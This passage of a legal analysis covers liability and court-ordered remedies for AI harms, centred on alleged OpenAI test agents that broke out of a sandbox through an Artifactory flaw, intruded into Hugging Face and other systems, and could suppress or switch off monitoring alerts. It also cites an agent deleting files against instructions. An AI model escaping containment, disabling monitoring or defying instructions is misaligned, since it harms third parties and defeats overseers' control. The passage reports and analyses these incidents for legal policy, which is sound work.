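Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that typically results from it. In technically complex cases, if a claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure but shows that a defect or a causal connection is likely, the court must presume whichever of these the claimant can't fully prove. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to show this difficulty. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

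In the tax case, the agent's deletion of a folder against a written instruction might count as an obvious malfunction. Lost files are the typical result of such a malfunction, so the client could establish both defect and causation with little more than the log. A manufacturer also cannot reduce its liability by showing that a third party's act contributed to the harm, which could matter in a shooting case.

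But the directive protects only human beings and does not cover the loss of data that people use for professional purposes. Neither Hugging Face nor a business client of the accounting firm could use it. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make proof easier in claims that do depend on fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. The national laws matter because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. If a country is late, its judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and some claimants may be able to sue the state for the delay.

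### The incentive not to look

All this evidence depends on someone having looked for problems. A developer that studies how its agents fail creates documents that a plaintiff can later demand, and knowing about a danger can expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan fears that this will discourage such research, and calls relying on liability alone "in certain respects perverse" because the public depends heavily on these companies to discover the dangers.

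If courts treat a company as careless for failing to run an obvious test, that corrects this problem only for known dangers, because a jury can't easily blame a company for not running a test that no one had invented.

Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating risks properly. Two developers have voluntarily taken some steps towards this. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,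 though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Assessors like these could be valuable witnesses because they would have seen the model and the company's controls before anyone was hurt, and with no lawsuit in mind. But both companies gave them access voluntarily, and OpenAI's assessors can examine only what the company agreed to.

Using outside assessors doesn't remove a developer's incentive to avoid looking for problems, because a plaintiff can subpoena their reports too. Congress dealt with a similar problem in aviation by barring the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a plane crash as evidence in suits for damages, while leaving its investigators' factual findings available. A similar rule for AI could protect an assessor's opinions but leave the logs and test results open to plaintiffs. The rule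 would have to be narrow, or a developer could hide what it knew by telling an assessor first.

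## Orders a court could write and enforce

A court can be sure that a defendant did wrong and still be unable to write an order it could supervise. If the client proves that the agent destroyed her records and the company pays her, the judge has nothing left to do. But if she also wants an order making the agent safe for everyone else, the judge has to decide what "safe" requires, check whether the company is complying, and act if it isn't.

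### *Juliana v. United States*

In 2015, 21 young people sued the federal government, claiming that its support for fossil fuels violated their constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life. They wanted the government to plan how to "phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down excess atmospheric CO2", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Watch* (2020). In January 2020, a federal appeals court voted two to one to order the suit dismissed.

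In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit majority accepted that climate change had injured some of the plaintiffs and that there was enough evidence that federal policy had contributed to it. It held that the plaintiffs still lacked standing because no court could give them the national energy plan they needed. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids’ Climate Change Lawsuit Against Federal Government* quotes the majority's view that a federal court may not "order, design, supervise, or implement" such a plan. The majority relied partly on *Rucho*, reasoning that if judges could not compare an election map with a baseline, they could hardly judge a national energy plan and keep judging it for decades.

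Judge Josephine Staton replied in dissent that the plaintiffs did not need a remedy that would cure climate change. *Redressability of Climate Change Injuries After Juliana* (Lifson, Bustos and Brunstein, 2020) defends her position by citing *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court accepted a remedy that would only slow the growth of emissions. The majority had treated that case as different because the states in it were enforcing a procedural right, which lightened their burden. Staton answered that the procedural right only spared the states from proving that the agency would change its mind. The Supreme Court still had to decide whether a partial remedy was enough, and it ruled that one was. She also pointed out that judges had supervised school desegregation for decades.

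Judges have also supervised prisons. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld an order that California reduce its prison population to 137.5% of design capacity. The state could choose how to comply, and the court only had to check the population figure. The *Juliana* plaintiffs also had a numerical target, 350 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but the United States could not reach it alone, so missing it would not have shown that the government had disobeyed.

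An AI company, by contrast, controls its own tests, and an order against it does not put a judge in charge of national policy. But the order can still be difficult to supervise. In the English case *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket reopen, although its lease required it to stay open. Lord Hoffmann explained that a judge can easily order someone to achieve a result, because the judge can inspect the finished work, but an order to carry on an activity may bring the parties back to court repeatedly to argue about whether the defendant is doing it properly.

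### Six kinds of order

The orders a court might make against an AI developer differ in how much they leave for the judge to decide later. Here they are in ascending order, with an example of each from the Hugging Face intrusion:

| Order | Example | What the judge may have to decide later |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Pay for Hugging Face's losses | Nothing, once the company pays |
| Civil penalty | Pay the state for each violation | Nothing, once the company pays |
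| Ban on a defined act | Do not use other people's passwords | Whether an alleged breach happened |
| Required safeguard | Cut test agents off from the internet | Whether the safeguard is in place and still works on newer models |
| Outside monitor | Let an expert inspect the tests | Disputes about the monitor's access and findings |
| Reform of all safety practice | Make all testing safe | What counts as safe, for as long as the order lasts |

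The orders that are easiest to supervise may do the least to prevent another accident. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews nearly 100 earlier remedies from settlements and court cases, including cases over tobacco and medicines. It concludes that money alone seldom changes how a company behaves, especially one that can easily afford to pay. Four of its eight writers work for Tech Justice Law, which represents people suing OpenAI, so they have an interest in judges accepting broad orders.

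That conclusion is most convincing for companies that profit from the harmful conduct itself, such as a social network that earns more when teenagers can't put their phones down. OpenAI earned nothing from the attack on Hugging Face. But it may have saved time by testing with weak barriers, and damages would give it a reason to slow down only if they exceeded the value of that time.

### What the Hugging Face plaintiffs want

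LASST wants a court to ban a defined act. Bot Mutiny quotes LASST's request for an order that would stop OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorisation, directly or through agents it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Private plaintiffs like LASST cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law.

The title of the California attorney general's complaint lists abatement, an injunction and civil penalties. Boone reports that the attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from its allegedly risky practices.

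The penalties could be very small. California law allows at most $2,500 for each act of unfair competition. As in Florida's suit, the total depends on what the court counts. If it counted only the 80 or so times that OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, it could impose at most about $200,000.

A 2023 California statute lets the attorney general ask for the profits, but they would be hard to calculate because a test of an unreleased model brings in no revenue. An expert would have to estimate how much sooner OpenAI released its products because it tested them carelessly, and how much it earned from those extra weeks of sales.

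Before ordering any change in conduct, the judge has to find that the wrong is likely to happen again. OpenAI can point to the safeguards it has added since July. But LASST's complaint also describes an attack on the software library RubyGems in May and intrusions into Australian government websites, according to Constantin. Boone adds that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Unless the safeguards turn out to be very good, this is strong evidence that another escape is likely.

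Boone sums up the state's request as an order for OpenAI to change its ways. No judge could enforce an order in those words, and much will therefore depend on the terms the state proposes.

### Why an order has to be specific

A federal injunction must describe in reasonable detail what the defendant has to do or stop doing, and it cannot simply refer the defendant to another document. California courts also require an injunction to be definite enough for people to know how to obey it. People who break an injunction can be fined for contempt, so they need to know in advance what would break it.

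The Supreme Court enforced this requirement in *International Longshoremen's Association v. Philadelphia Marine Trade Association* (1967). A judge had told a dockworkers' union to comply with an arbitrator's award, refused to explain what that meant, and then fined the union $100,000 a day for disobeying. The Court reversed because nobody could tell what the order required.

Judges object to injunctions that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. If a judge ordered OpenAI "not to be negligent", every later accident could lead to a contempt hearing, and the order wouldn't specify which precautions to take. The company would also lose the jury that normally decides what reasonable care requires.

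*LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) is the closest precedent for an order to reform a company's whole safety practice. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed data on about 9,300 patients. The commission ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" data security programme. A federal appeals court threw the order out because it did not require or prohibit any specific act. The court imagined the commission repeatedly asking for another safeguard, the laboratory's expert disagreeing, and the judge adding requirements until the court was running the business. An order that OpenAI adopt "reasonable" AI safety practices would have the same flaw.

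Florida filed a request for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in Highlands County on 28 September, according to News Service of Florida's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The injunction would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The ban on offering ChatGPT to minors is fairly definite, although the court would have to say how carefully OpenAI must check ages. The court could enforce the second ban only if it specified who the third parties are and what their guardrails must do.

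A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe has asked for both a narrow order and a broad one. She says ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who stalked her. In April, her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked a San Francisco judge to make OpenAI cut off the man's account and ensure that he had not opened new ones. OpenAI would know whom that order covered. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that her suit also asks the court to stop OpenAI from providing therapy through ChatGPT. That order would have to distinguish therapy from a sympathetic reply to someone who has had a bad day.

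LASST's ban mostly repeats California's computer-access statute, so OpenAI can object that it only orders the company to obey the law. But courts sometimes allow such orders when the statute itself is definite, and people can usually tell whether they have permission to run commands on someone else's server. A judge could make the ban clearer by listing the forbidden acts, such as using passwords their owner never gave OpenAI.

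The word "knowingly" is a bigger problem, as it is in the statute. LASST could win the order, but it might not cover another intrusion that OpenAI's staff failed to notice.

### When an agent breaks the order

Suppose a judge left out "knowingly" and an agent then broke into another company's systems. In a federal court, the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI had violated a clear order, but not that it had intended to. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper* (1949), an employer under orders to obey a wage statute found new ways to underpay its workers, and the Supreme Court held that the employer could be in contempt even if it had not meant to disobey. A company can usually defend itself by showing that it took all reasonable steps to comply or that compliance was impossible.

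English law is stricter. In a 1994 case about ready-mixed concrete, local managers fixed prices in breach of a court order, although their employers had told them not to. The House of Lords held that the companies were in contempt anyway, because they acted through their employees. A court that treated AI agents the same way would not excuse a developer just because it had told its agents to obey the order.

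The Hugging Face suits are in California's courts, where the rules are more lenient. California treats contempt almost as a crime, so the plaintiff must prove wilful disobedience beyond reasonable doubt, and the ordinary fine is at most $1,000. In unfair competition cases, public prosecutors can seek up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction. If a judge counted one violation for each of the 700 agents said to have joined the July attack, the maximum would be $4.2 million. Counting one per day of the attack would make it about $18,000.

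A developer may be able to predict how often its AI agents will misbehave, even if it can't predict what any one agent will do. If an agent escapes in one of every 10,000 test runs, a company that does 50,000 runs should expect about five escapes and has a more than 99% chance of at least one. A company that knew these figures and went ahead could not call the escape an accident. It could have obeyed the order by disconnecting the machines or postponing the test.

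This reasoning would be unfair if applied to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. If a court ordered OpenAI to make sure ChatGPT never gave a dangerous answer about suicide, the company could be certain of complying only by shutting ChatGPT down. A judge could instead require particular safeguards, or set a maximum failure rate and have an expert measure the actual rate in a random sample of conversations.

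For agents, the most enforceable order would cover what the company's staff do. A judge could forbid OpenAI from running hacking tests on any machine with a route to the internet. According to LASST's complaint, as described in Bot Mutiny, the agents were allowed to connect only to an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory, and by 26 May they had used a flaw in it to get online. If the order had been in force then, OpenAI could have argued that it reasonably believed the tests were cut off from the internet. That defence would have been much weaker after the repairs of 5 July, and the judge would have wanted to know what OpenAI had checked before it restarted the tests two days later.

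### The states' settlement with Meta

Courts can supervise more than this when the defendant agrees. In August 2026, during trial, Meta settled with 51 attorneys general over claims that it had designed Instagram and Facebook to keep children and teenagers using them compulsively. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the deal on 26 August as a consent judgment, a settlement with the force of a court order. It gives Meta six months to change its products and provides for payments of up to $17.2 billion over ten years, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

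Teenagers will generally get no more than two hours a day on the two apps combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also hide like counts by default, strengthen its age checks and offer teenagers a non-personalised feed. An independent auditor, with access to Meta's staff, systems and unprivileged records, will report to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general and publish summaries. If Meta breaks the terms, the states can go back to the courts that entered the judgments, which keep the power to enforce them (JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026)). The states would only have to show that Meta had broken its agreement, without proving again that Instagram harms children.

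No judge could have derived a two-hour limit from consumer protection law, but Meta consented to it, and the Supreme Court held in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986) that a consent judgment may give plaintiffs more than a court could have awarded after a trial. The limit may be arbitrary, but an auditor can check it easily. There will probably be more argument about what counts as a "stronger" age check. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design* warns that important decisions remain about how to carry out and evaluate the protections, and says oversight should focus on whether risks to young people actually fall.

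Meta's history is a good reason to worry about the auditor. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company, then called Facebook, to have an outside firm assess its privacy programme every two years. In 2017 the assessor, PwC, found the programme effective. The next year the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for breaking the settlement, so the order had consequences, but the assessor had not prevented the violation.

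The three technical experts who monitored Microsoft under a 2002 antitrust judgment did better. They had access to the company's source code and could test the documents it had to supply to rival software makers, instead of asking whether Microsoft had a sensible process for writing them. They found the documents incomplete and inaccurate. The court had planned to supervise Microsoft for five years but extended the main terms until 2011, largely because correcting the documents took so long.

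Chapman and colleagues want courts to appoint outside monitors with the power to audit companies. They also recommend experiments that withhold a company's product changes from a random group of users, so that a monitor can compare that group with the users who got the changes. They doubt that employee training does much by itself. Most of their proposals concern social networks and chatbots, but the power to audit would be useful for hacking tests too. OpenAI already gives outside assessors access on terms it agreed to, but a court could order access that the company could not withdraw.

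In the Hugging Face cases, a judge could require a monitor to try to break out of the test environment before each new model's first hacking test, and forbid the test until the monitor had tried and failed. The judge would then only have to decide whether the monitor made the attempt and what the monitor found. Because more capable models may find exits that the monitor missed, the order should also require OpenAI to stop testing and tell the court if an agent escapes. Either side could then ask the judge to change the terms, which courts allow when the facts have changed significantly since the order.
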